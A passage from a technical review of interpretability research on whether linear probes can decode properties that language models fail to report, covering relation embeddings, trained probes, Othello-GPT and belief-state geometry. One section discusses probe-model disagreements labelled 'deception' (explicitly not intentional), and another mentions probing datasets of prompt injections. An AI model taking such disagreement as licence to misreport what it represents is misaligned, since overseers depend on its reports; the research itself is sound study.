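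The entity lens adapts the Jacobian lens, which averages Jacobians over a large body of general text. It instead puts each entity into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and uses the Jacobians Jᵢ at eight reference entities of the same type, such as other countries. For an entity e, the lens is the average of Jᵢsₑ over the references. A contrastive version averages Jᵢ(sₑ − sᵢ), which removes what the entity shares with the references. The output matrix turns the result into a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and the score for a relation depends on the median rank of the model's own answer.

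Across 28 relations, the contrastive score correlated with LRE faithfulness (ρ = 0.74). The table shows ten of these relations, with the lens scores converted to approximate ranks.

| Relation | LRE faithfulness, GPT-J | LRE faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B | Median rank of the answer under the entity lens, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's country | 0.44 | 0.89 | 3 |
| Country's largest city | 0.92 | 0.92 | 6 |
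| Country's capital | 0.88 | 0.88 | 7 |
| Person's native language | 0.65 | 0.92 | 49 |
| Landmark's continent | 0.56 | 0.92 | 270 |
| Person's occupation | 0.49 | 0.71 | 550 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.47 | 3,200 |
| Person's father | 0.07 | 0.07 | 5,100 |
| Country's currency | 0.58 | 0.40 | 31,000 |
| Company's chief executive | 0.06 | 0.05 | 32,000 |

The two faithfulness columns are not strictly comparable. Hernandez and colleagues scored only correct answers, while Rohweder and colleagues scored whatever the model answered. They also chose the layer and β on the same subjects they scored, which biases the results in the LRE's favor. Subject to that bias, faithfulness was above 0.6 for 17 of their 28 relations.

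Rohweder and colleagues attribute the correlation to salience, proposing that a relation is linearly decodable to the extent that the subject readily evokes the answer. To check this without the lens, they let the model write freely about each subject and recorded how often it mentioned the true object. It mentioned the country for 96% of cities, but the father for only 11% of people. Across the 14 relations they could measure, this rate correlated at 0.57 with how often the object was in the lens's top five.

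The number of possible answers explains the main outliers. An LRE can do well on the gender of a name even though the answer isn't salient, because there are only two possible answers. The same applies to the continent a landmark is on, since the data has about 189 landmarks per continent. LREs did even worse than the lens predicted for fathers, mothers and chief executives, where almost every subject has a different answer. The relation between people and their universities looks more linear than it is, because the standard method scores only the first token and the model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people.

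The correlation varies with the model and the prompt. Across seven models, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.74. For Qwen3-8B, adding a line break before the prompt raised it from 0.34 to 0.66, and passing the subject's state through the output matrix predicted faithfulness better, with a correlation of 0.79. Within a relation, the lens only weakly predicts which individual facts the LRE will get right, with a median correlation of 0.24. Ambiguous names are part of the problem. For example, the star "rho01 Cnc" evoked "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control.

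Rohweder and colleagues also tested the contributions of the subject and the relation separately. An LRE adds a constant vector, called the anchor, to a term that depends on the subject. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the LRE for capitals produced 12 correct answers. Keeping its anchor but taking the subject term from the LRE for largest cities still produced 12 correct capitals, while the anchor alone produced none. For this pair of relations, the question seems to contribute mostly a constant that selects among things already encoded in the subject's state, as the salience account predicts.

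Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, found similar overlap by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Maps trained for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a character trait were nearly interchangeable, with faithfulness around 0.65 in any combination. They concluded that linear maps extract coarse properties, such as gender or country, rather than encoding specific relations. This is a mild restriction for the present question, since a faithful map for "city in country" still shows that the country is linearly decodable, but not that the model represents the relation between the city and the country.

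### Training a probe on the model's answers

Slopes at a handful of subjects are an indirect way to find a linear map. The alternative is to fit one to thousands of examples, as Valer and colleagues did for four properties of whole sentences: language (20 options), tense (three), whether the sentence states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. Their probe takes the context-only state and outputs a probability for each permitted answer. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's own probabilities,

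D = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / r(y)]

where p(y) is the model's probability for answer y after the question, r(y) is the probe's, and the sum runs over the permitted answers. The divergence is zero only if the two agree exactly. This makes it a stricter test than faithfulness, which depends only on the top answer.

For tense, the average divergence was about 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For scale, suppose a model gives "past" a probability of 0.90 and splits the rest evenly. A probe that gives it 0.83 has a divergence of 0.02, and one that gives it 0.60 has a divergence of 0.23, but both pick "past". The real probes likewise matched the top answers equally well in the two models.

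The next table shows the middle-layer results, ordered by how well each model answered. The last column shows the divergence when the experimenters shuffled the hidden states among the sentences.

| Property and model | Model's answers against the truth (F1) | Probe against the model's answers (F1) | KL divergence | KL divergence, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 2.04 |
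| Tense, Gemma-2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 1.70 |
| Tense, Llama-3.1 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Truth, Llama-3.1 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Truth, Gemma-2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Fact or opinion, Llama-3.1 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Language, Gemma-2 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 2.19 | 6.16 |
| Fact or opinion, Gemma-2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The better a model answered, the better a linear probe reproduced its answers, with no exception among the eight cases. That supports the first half of the claim, though eight cases from four properties is a small sample. The pattern is less consistent when measured by divergence, partly because Gemma-2 gives more extreme probabilities, which are harder to match. Gemma-2's fact-or-opinion result means little, because its answer probabilities hardly varied from sentence to sentence and the probe did worse than one trained on shuffled states.

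Llama-3.1 answered badly on facts and opinions, with an F1 of 0.63 against the true labels. A linear probe had the same F1 against those labels, but an F1 of 0.88 against the model's own answers. The probe can therefore decode wrong answers from the earlier state too.

The layers where probes did well differed by property. In Llama-3.1, probes for language and tense did well from the early layers, while those for truth and for fact or opinion improved towards the middle. In both models, the divergence tended to rise again in the last layers. The "all or none" theorem of Marconato and colleagues applies only to the final layer, so it doesn't cover the layers with the best linear fits.

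Changing the wording of the question had modest effects in Llama-3.1. Asking in Italian instead of English what language a sentence was in lowered the probe's match from 0.98 to 0.90, and the choice between "True/False", "Valid/Invalid" and "Yes/No" hardly mattered. Gemma-2 was more sensitive to wording. Its match on language fell from 0.62 to 0.51 with Italian or Spanish instructions, and its results on truth varied with the labels in early layers, but much less by the middle of the network.

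### What the LRE misses

Valer and colleagues ran LREs on the same four properties, and the LREs came close to the trained probe only for truth. For tense in Gemma-2, the LRE's F1 for matching the model was 0.48, compared with 0.95 for the probe. The LRE used a different prompt, so the comparison is inexact, but a gap this wide suggests that an LRE's failure is poor evidence that a model stores a property nonlinearly.

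Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, reached the same conclusion for facts about named things. They trained affine maps from the state at the end of a subject's name to the row of the output matrix for the answer's first token, and tested them on held-out subjects. They used a benchmark built from Wikipedia and counted a fact as known if the correct token was among the model's top three. For known facts, the maps ranked the right token first out of the whole vocabulary 53% to 55% of the time in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Performance peaked about three-quarters of the way through each network. These figures are averages over relations, so they don't show whether more training data would improve results for the hardest relations, such as chief executives.

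Ravfogel and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers to memorise random facts about 4,096 subjects. When the subjects' input vectors could change during training, each vector became roughly a sum of the vectors for its answers, and a linear map for each relation recovered those answers almost perfectly. When the input vectors were frozen at random values, a wide enough network could still learn every fact, but linear maps on those vectors did no better than chance. The network had stored the facts in its other weights. A model can therefore answer perfectly without storing any answers linearly in the subject's vector, although the frozen vectors are artificial.

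Trained probes can also find an attribute when the prompt is about a different one. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, gave Llama models prompts about the atomic number of 50 chemical elements and trained linear probes to predict each element's group, its column in the periodic table. Up to the middle layers, the probes did as well as on prompts about the group. In later layers they did much worse, which fits the loss of subject information that Hernandez and colleagues saw in GPT-J. Fifty elements are a small sample, but the result supports the idea that models compute facts about a subject before they process a question about one of them.

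### Putting the question first

In a related design, the question comes before the text. LeVi, David and Fomin, in *An Introspective Lens for Mining Reasoning Features in Language Models*, put a fixed question Q in front of every input p and record the difference between two hidden states at one chosen point,

m(Q + p) − m(p)

where m(p) is the state for the input alone. They call this a prefix lens. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they found that the difference was linear at the point of reading and agreed with the model's own label for the input, both on 18 datasets of prompt injections (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions) and on a set of 80 objects. Adding the direction to the model's states reversed its yes-or-no answer for 11 or 12 of 12 neutral objects, so the model evidently uses it.

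The prefix lens measures something different from an LRE or a probe on the context-only state. Once the model has read Q, it can compute the answer by any nonlinear route, and the subtraction then removes what was present without the question. Even an exclusive-or could appear as a clean direction in the difference, so the result is no evidence that the answer was present before the question.

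## Can a probe read what the model gets wrong when asked?

Hernandez and colleagues studied only facts that the model completed correctly. For the comparison, we also need to know how often linear probes recover properties that a model reports badly.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They asked GPT-2 XL and GPT-J questions directly, and trained linear probes on each model's final hidden state to classify question-answer pairs as right or wrong. On two datasets, the probes were slightly more accurate. For GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5% and the model's answers 61.8% on yes-or-no questions from web searches, and 88.6% and 84.1% on science exam questions. On a third dataset, of true and false statements written by crowdworkers, the probe scored 71.0%, while the model's answers were at chance (50.4%).

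Liu and colleagues sorted these disagreements by confidence, whereas some researchers had interpreted them as models lying. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "deception", which here doesn't imply intention, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. In "heterogeneity", the model and the probe do well on different questions. Only the crowdworkers' statements produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there. On the other two datasets, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of the two raised GPT-J's accuracy on science questions to 90.5%, so each had information that the other lacked. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

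Later studies found wider gaps. *Structured but Silent* tests what four models represent about the capabilities a request calls for. Each request has three labels. The source label records whether the assistant has to fetch outside information, the transformation label whether it has to calculate or compare, and the world effect label whether it has to change something, such as making a booking. "Look for all utility bills due this month and pay the highest" needs all three. The probes read the state at the end of the request, before any question about the labels. When asking for the labels, the researchers gave the models the definitions and four solved examples. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 920 requests.

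| Label | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 97.3% | 78.8% |
| Transformation | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| World effect | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| All three correct | 94.0% | 68.0% |

Only the probe got all three labels right for 29.6% of the requests, and only the model's own answers did for 3.6%. The gap is largest for source and almost disappears for world effect, where the prompt included a mechanical rule to go by the literal verb, so that "find a hotel" changes nothing even if the user means to book one. This suggests that part of the gap comes from the model's unfamiliarity with the labelling scheme, which the probe could learn from 1,600 labelled requests.

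### Thousands of labels against four examples

The text-only classifiers in *Structured but Silent* used the same 1,600 labelled requests as the probes and reached 83% to 86%. They also beat the model's answers, without using any hidden states. An ordinary classifier with enough labels could therefore close about 18 points of the 26-point gap between Llama's probe and Llama's answers.

The hidden states still contain more than these classifiers could find in the wording. The researchers wrote 220 requests with misleading cues. For example, one asks about a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the request already includes the number. Llama's probe got all three labels right for 60% of these requests, compared with at most 39% for the text-only classifiers. The comparison with the model's own answers covers only the main test set, so it is unclear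 whether the model can report what its probe finds in these requests.

The probe is trained on labels, so a fairer comparison trains the model on them too. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-and-answer pairs and compared its answers with those of a probe on the original model. The probe no longer had a general advantage. It did better by 1.7% on the web questions, but the fine-tuned model did better by 6.9% on science questions and 4.0% on the crowdworkers' statements.

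Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, ran this test on a task with a much larger gap. They asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models compared two numbers in the same notation perfectly, but did badly when only one was in scientific notation. A linear probe at the end of the question usually identified the larger number. The model's output matrix can't explain the probe's success, because its linear readout reproduces the model's own answers, including the wrong ones.

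The researchers trained the probes on 8,000 comparisons, then fine-tuned the models to answer the same 8,000. The next table gives accuracy on 1,600 new comparisons.

| Model | Answer after one example | Answer after fine-tuning | Probe on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
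| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 96.2% | 98.9% |
| Average | 57.3% | 91.6% | 96.4% |

Equal training reduced the average gap from 39 points to 5. This is the most direct evidence on the objection about labels. Most of the gap on this task reflects a lack of training in giving the answer, but a smaller gap remains in six of the seven models. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the result doesn't establish that the original model could have answered correctly. The training may have connected an existing comparison to the output or built a new one. When Yuchi and colleagues also trained the hidden states to support a linear probe, average spoken accuracy rose further to 94.8%.

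They also found some support for the idea that reportability and decodability go together. Across the seven models, answer accuracy correlated strongly with probe performance in the first three layers, although those probes were weak. The best probes were in later layers and did well in every model, including those that answered at chance. When a comparison appears late in the network, the remaining layers may not be able to turn it into an answer.

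### Another prompt might succeed

A model that fails on one prompt may still be able to report the property. Given one solved example, Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the same position, first or second, as the correct number in that example. Five examples with the correct number in alternating positions removed this bias and improved accuracy in all the models, but the open models stayed near chance when the two numbers differed by less than about 7%.

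Changing the answer format had an even larger effect in a study of causal questions. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave models short stories whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. They trained linear probes on stories that agree with common sense and tested them on 80 items that contradict it. Across nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes were right 97% to 100% of the time, while the models' answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. The gap was 62 percentage points in the smallest model and 47 to 53 in the others.

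On these items, Qwen2.5-7B answered the question "Did c cause e?" correctly only 26% of the time, and replacing "Yes/No" with "True/False" did not help. When it instead chose between options A and B, each an arrow from one event to the other, it was right 98.8% of the time, about as often as the probe. Whether this model can report causal direction therefore depends on the prompt, so the case is not evidence that a linearly stored property can be impossible to report.

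The probe result is also weaker than it looks. Ding and Zhang paired each question about whether c causes e with one about whether e causes c, and they acknowledge that the probe's label partly coincides with the form of the question. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the form. They found that removing the relevant direction from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B erased 96% of the difference between the model's next-token predictions for the two forms, but moving the hidden state along that direction barely changed the accuracy of the model's answers. We would expect both results from a direction that distinguishes the two forms without determining the answer.

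To separate causation from wording, they also wrote controlled items that distinguished direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On these items, the probe and the yes-or-no answers of Qwen2.5-14B were both right every time. This supports the claim that the model represents direct causation, but because the model made no errors, it can't show whether a probe reads what the model gets wrong. When they excluded two families of items from the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8%, while the model's answers were still all correct. Probes trained on one wording of the original questions averaged only 67% on other wordings.

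Models can also outperform probes on questions about themselves. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), a model's statements about which ingredients it would use predicted its later choices with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the best probe, which was nonlinear.

### Facts that a model can rank but not produce

For factual knowledge, a probe and a prompt often do different jobs. A model asked who makes a certain bus has to produce a name, while a probe may only have to judge a name it is given. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put both on the same scale by measuring how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones:

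K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

One question put to Gemma-2-9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, making eight right-wrong pairs. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. "Volvo" was more probable than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" was more probable than none, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, was 3/8. Asking the model whether each candidate was true raised K to 5/8. A linear probe on the hidden state after the question and the candidate ranked all eight pairs correctly.

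The researchers repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models, used another language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it was not among the samples. The probe had a higher average K than every score based on the models' outputs, for every model and type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

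The objection about labels applies only in part here. The probe was trained on other facts, so it could not have learned from its labels who makes the Volvo B58. It could still have learned which signals in a hidden state tend to accompany correct answers, and the researchers compared it with scoring methods that had no such training. The objection about prompts is stronger. In every setting, asking the model to verify answers ranked them better than using the probability of generating them, and this accounts for Llama's small gap. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question to limit the computation required.

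The probe also decodes a narrower property than the manufacturer's identity. It detects whether a proposed answer is right, so someone has to supply the name first. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't do that.

A model may be able to state some knowledge that seems hidden if it gets a better cue. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, without reading any hidden states. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, including two that asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say where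 the band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

The definitions widen this gap, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Still, the models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they could choose from several answers, so the facts were available to them in some form. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only to a probe. They did not test this on the questions from *Inside-Out*, so it is unclear how much of the gap in that paper a better prompt would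 close.

### Can word associations do the probe's work?

A probe may succeed because certain words tend to occur together, even if the model has computed nothing about the property. Suppose a probe predicts a town's latitude from its name. The model might represent the town's location, or the probe might rely only on the name's resemblance to other names from the same country.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well a probe can predict properties of the world from such associations alone. Earlier researchers had trained linear probes on Llama-2's hidden states to predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. Barenholtz replaced the hidden states with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. For names of several words, Barenholtz averaged the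 words' vectors, so no language model processed the names.

On the original test items, the static vectors explained 50% to 59% of the variance in coordinates and 42% to 57% of the variance in year of death. Probes on Llama-2-7B explained about 87% for coordinates and 78% for year of death. The model's advantage came mostly from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within countries, latitudes predicted from the model correlated at only 0.35 with the true ones, though this was well above the 0.06 for one set of static vectors.

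Some of the difference comes from ambiguous names. Barenholtz also tried static vectors that stand for Wikipedia articles, so that two people with the same name have different vectors. These explained 80% of the variance in year of death, about the same as Llama-2 on the same people. For places, they explained 79%, compared with about 90% for Llama-2, and their typical error was about 2,450 km, compared with 760 km. The static vectors have an advantage in this comparison because each is already matched to the right article, while the model has to identify the person or place from the name.

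The same method works for less concrete properties. Static vectors distinguished sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers had reported AUCs of 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. In stories whose writer had to avoid naming the character's emotion, static vectors identified the correct emotion from twelve options 41% to 51% of the time.

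The properties remain just as decodable from a model's hidden states, but these results change what decodability means for the comparison with reportability. If a probe can recover any property that correlates with word use, then nearly every property that people can label will be decodable to some degree, whether or not the model can report it, and there will be little variation in decodability for reportability to predict.

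Word associations probably don't explain the result on number comparison. An average of word vectors ignores order, so it would be the same for "5.7 × 10² or 580" and "580 or 5.7 × 10²", although the larger number comes second in one and first in the other. Word associations also explain the result on causal questions poorly, since reversing cause and effect leaves the words nearly unchanged, but there the probe may have relied on the form of the question. *Structured but Silent* addresses the objection directly with its text-only classifiers and misleading requests. The objection is stronger for *Inside-Out*. In the Volvo example, both right answers share a word with the question and none of the wrong ones do.

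### A copy that questions don't reach

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) describes one way information can be linearly decodable and still fail to inform an answer. After reading "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", a model represents Alice's height in two slots, which are sets of directions for encoding traits. Her height is in the current-entity slot at the words about Alice and in the prior-entity slot at the words about Bob, where it amounts to "the previous person is tall".

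To find the slots, the researchers wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, without necessarily naming it. They recorded Qwen3-32B's hidden state h at the full stop of each sentence, in layer 45 of 64, and trained a probe to predict the trait of every character described so far. The probe has four linear classifiers, one per slot, and combines their scores:

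p = softmax(α₁W₁h + α₂W₂h + α₃W₃h + α₄W₄h)

Wₖh gives slot k's scores for the 15 traits. The weights α add up to one and depend on h through a separate routing matrix for each character. At a full stop in Bob's description, the probe can therefore use one classifier to predict Bob's trait and another to predict Alice's.

Training did not specify what each slot should represent, but the probe consistently used one classifier for whichever character the text was describing and another for the previous character. The two classifiers' weights were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so the model does not simply copy a trait forward in the same code. Accuracy over all characters and positions was 29.7% with one classifier, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with 6.7% for guessing. These averages include characters from much earlier in the text, whose traits were hard to recover. Because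 the weights α depend on the hidden state, the full probe is not strictly linear, but ordinary linear probes trained separately for each position and character gave a similar pattern.

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested which record the model uses to answer questions. They prepared two versions of a list, one with "Alice is tall" and one with "Alice is funny", and asked the model whether anyone was tall. Copying the states at Alice's words from the first version into the second pushed the model towards "yes". Copying the states at Bob's words, which contain the record that the previous person is tall, had almost no effect. The result was the same when the model had to name the tall character.

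The model uses the prior-entity slot to answer questions about how two neighbouring characters are related, but not questions about one character's traits. When asked who came after Alice, it relied partly on information, stored at the words about Bob, that the previous person was Alice. When asked whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits, it became more likely to report a conflict after the researchers added a conflicting trait to the slot.

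This happens because, to answer "Who is tall?", attention heads search earlier positions for the direction that means "the current person is tall". They find it at Alice's words but not at Bob's, where her height is represented in a nearly orthogonal direction. This separation is useful because a search that matched both directions could lead the model to answer that Bob is tall.

These experiments avoid the objection about labels, since copying hidden states from one prompt to another requires no trained probe. They also show more than a failed prompt would, because they identify a record that the model does not use when it answers correctly. But they cover only a few forms of question, and Alice's height is still reportable, since the model reports it correctly from the other record.

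The limitation matters when a sentence links two facts to the same word. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", "food" has to be linked to Alice as preparer and Bob as consumer. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance when asked who prepared or consumed what, and larger open models also made frequent mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually handled the combined sentences correctly. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these models might store both facts on one word or spread them over neighbouring tokens, but they did not establish the mechanism. A model that reasons before answering may also avoid the problem by rewriting the combined sentence as separate ones.

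## How are properties stored that a model cannot be asked about?

All the properties so far had a name that a researcher could put in a prompt. A network trained only on board game moves has no language, so nobody can ask it anything. A language model may also compute a quantity that people have no word for, or use a property that people can name but the model can't describe when asked. If unreportable properties tend to be stored nonlinearly, linear probes should often fail in these cases.

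### Networks without language

An early result seemed to confirm this. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random but legal games of Othello. The network never saw a board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, while a nonlinear probe had an error as low as 1.7%. They concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

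Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned that conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by relabelling black and white as "mine" and "yours". Their linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, better than the best nonlinear probe for black and white. They also added the probes' directions to the network's states to change the owner of a square, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, so the network uses these directions.

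The relabelling works because colour is an exclusive-or of ownership and turn parity. Black moves on odd turns, so a piece is black if it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one. A linear probe cannot read colour from a network that stores ownership and turn parity separately. Linear probes reached 75% accuracy for colour, which is roughly what a probe would get by recognising every empty square, about half the board on average, and guessing the colour of the rest.

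A property can be linearly decodable because of a more organised code that a linear probe doesn't reveal. A full set of linear probes needs 192 directions, one for each pairing of 64 squares with three labels. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that instead learns a vector for each square, a vector for each label, and a map that combines them. It reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. They could calculate the linear probes' directions almost exactly from the parts of a larger version.

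Researchers can use Othello's rules to label positions, but they have no labels for a concept they don't know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, for concepts that chess players might not have. They looked for sparse vectors in the network's hidden layers that met a set of constraints for each concept, and kept only those that helped another AI system solve positions and carried information missing from human games. In one example position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Four top grandmasters became better at finding such moves after studying examples.

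Some concepts without a human name are therefore linear enough to find and teach. But Schut and colleagues assumed linearity in their search and acknowledge that they may have missed concepts with nonlinear representations, so their result can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts are linear.

### Quantities without names

Probability theory can supply labels where language has no word. Suppose a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit, and a reader starts at an unknown point. After seeing a single 1, the reader should give probability 2/3 to having just seen the fixed 1 and 1/3 to having just seen a random one. This pair of probabilities is the reader's belief state. It contains everything the past says about the future, and each new symbol changes it by Bayes' rule. If η is a row vector of probabilities over the source's hidden states, and T is the matrix of probabilities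 for emitting the new symbol and moving from one state to another, then

η′ = ηT / (ηT·1)

where the denominator is the sum of the entries of ηT, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on such sources and fitted linear maps from the transformers' activations to belief states. For a source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and a linear map recovered the fractal from the last layer. The last layer has to produce the next-symbol probabilities, and for this source the belief state is a linear function of those probabilities, which makes the result less surprising.

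Their other source emits two random bits and then the exclusive-or of the two. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next symbol. The last layer did not contain the geometry of these belief states, but a linear map recovered it from the states of all the layers joined into one vector. Distances in this representation matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). Probing only the last layer would have missed a property that the network stores linearly across several layers.

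Large language models do something similar with sources they have never seen. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources, most of them designed for the study. Linear probes on the last 5,000 positions predicted the belief state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled belief states failed. The researchers then replaced the part of the hidden state that the probe uses. The models' predictions stayed about as accurate when the replacement encoded the right belief state, and became much worse when it encoded an unrelated one.

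This is the best evidence that a language model can linearly store a quantity that has no name. It covers only sources that the models had learned to predict well. Nobody asked the models about the hidden states, so it is an assumption that the models can't report them. The models' layers also generally held better information about the next letter than their outputs reflected.

A less abstract experiment tested whether a model tracks a state that its text never gives. A researcher ran about 4,000 invented agent sessions through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. In each session, a user could log in, log out or fail to log in, and three failures locked the account permanently. The third failure produced the same error message as the first two. A linear probe identified the current state, out of six possibilities, with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that saw only the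 transcript. When the state depended on the order of events, the probe scored 80.8%, while any method that ignores order could have scored at most 60.4%.

The probe failed at counting. When only the order of events distinguished two failures from a lockout, it classified the state correctly 50.8% of the time, and no layer did meaningfully better. Stating the rule in the prompt raised this only to 56%. After two failures followed by five to eight uneventful turns, the probe identified the right state only 10% of the time and mostly predicted "locked".

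### Circles and curves

A model can also represent a property in a shape other than a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes language models that arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. The researchers found the circles by looking for groups of related directions that only make sense together. The models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and moving a hidden state around the circle changes the answer predictably. Anthropic researchers found a related representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku of the number of characters so far in a line of text. The counts lie in order along a curve that bends through several dimensions, at least when no prompt asks for the count. This representation helps the model predict where a line of fixed width will break.

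Storing values along a curve instead of a straight line can make individual values easier to read. If a network stores the counts 1, 2 and 3 as points on a straight line, no linear probe can pick out 2, because any threshold that separates 2 from 1 leaves 3 on the same side as 2. Suppose the points are instead (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 0). A probe can then pick out 2 using the second coordinate alone. When the days of the week lie on a circle, a linear probe can pick out any single day, because a straight line can separate each point from the rest.

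Linear probes do poorly on other questions about the same circle. If the days are numbered 1 to 7 and spaced evenly around it, a linear probe cuts the circle into two arcs, so it can separate the weekend from the working week perfectly. But it can classify at most five of the seven days correctly as odd or even, and a linear regression explains only 66% of the variance in the day number. Whether a curved representation counts as linearly decodable therefore depends on what the probe has to predict.

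The circles are also weak evidence that unreportable properties are stored nonlinearly. They represent days and months, which are among the easiest things to ask a language model about, yet their shape is more complicated than the representation of "mine" and "yours" in a network that can't be asked anything.

### Properties a model uses but cannot describe

The choice between "a" and "an" comes closest to a direct test, because researchers measured both what the models report and what they use internally. Kim and Lee varied their 500 artificial words along the direction that controls the article, and asked the models whether each word began with a consonant or vowel sound. The yes-or-no answers barely changed, and the changes were not consistently towards the right answer. Yet the models use this information even before the word appears. In late layers, the state from which a model predicts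 the article already contains a forecast of the word that follows it, and changing the forecast word's first sound along one direction reversed up to 84% to 90% of article choices.

Here a model stores a property linearly and uses it but fails to report it. Kim and Lee suggest that this happens because a model can learn which article goes with a word from ordinary text, but learns to talk about sounds from descriptions of pronunciation, which it has never seen for an invented word. The models had only one to three billion parameters, and the questions used essentially one wording, so the failure might disappear with a better prompt or a larger model.

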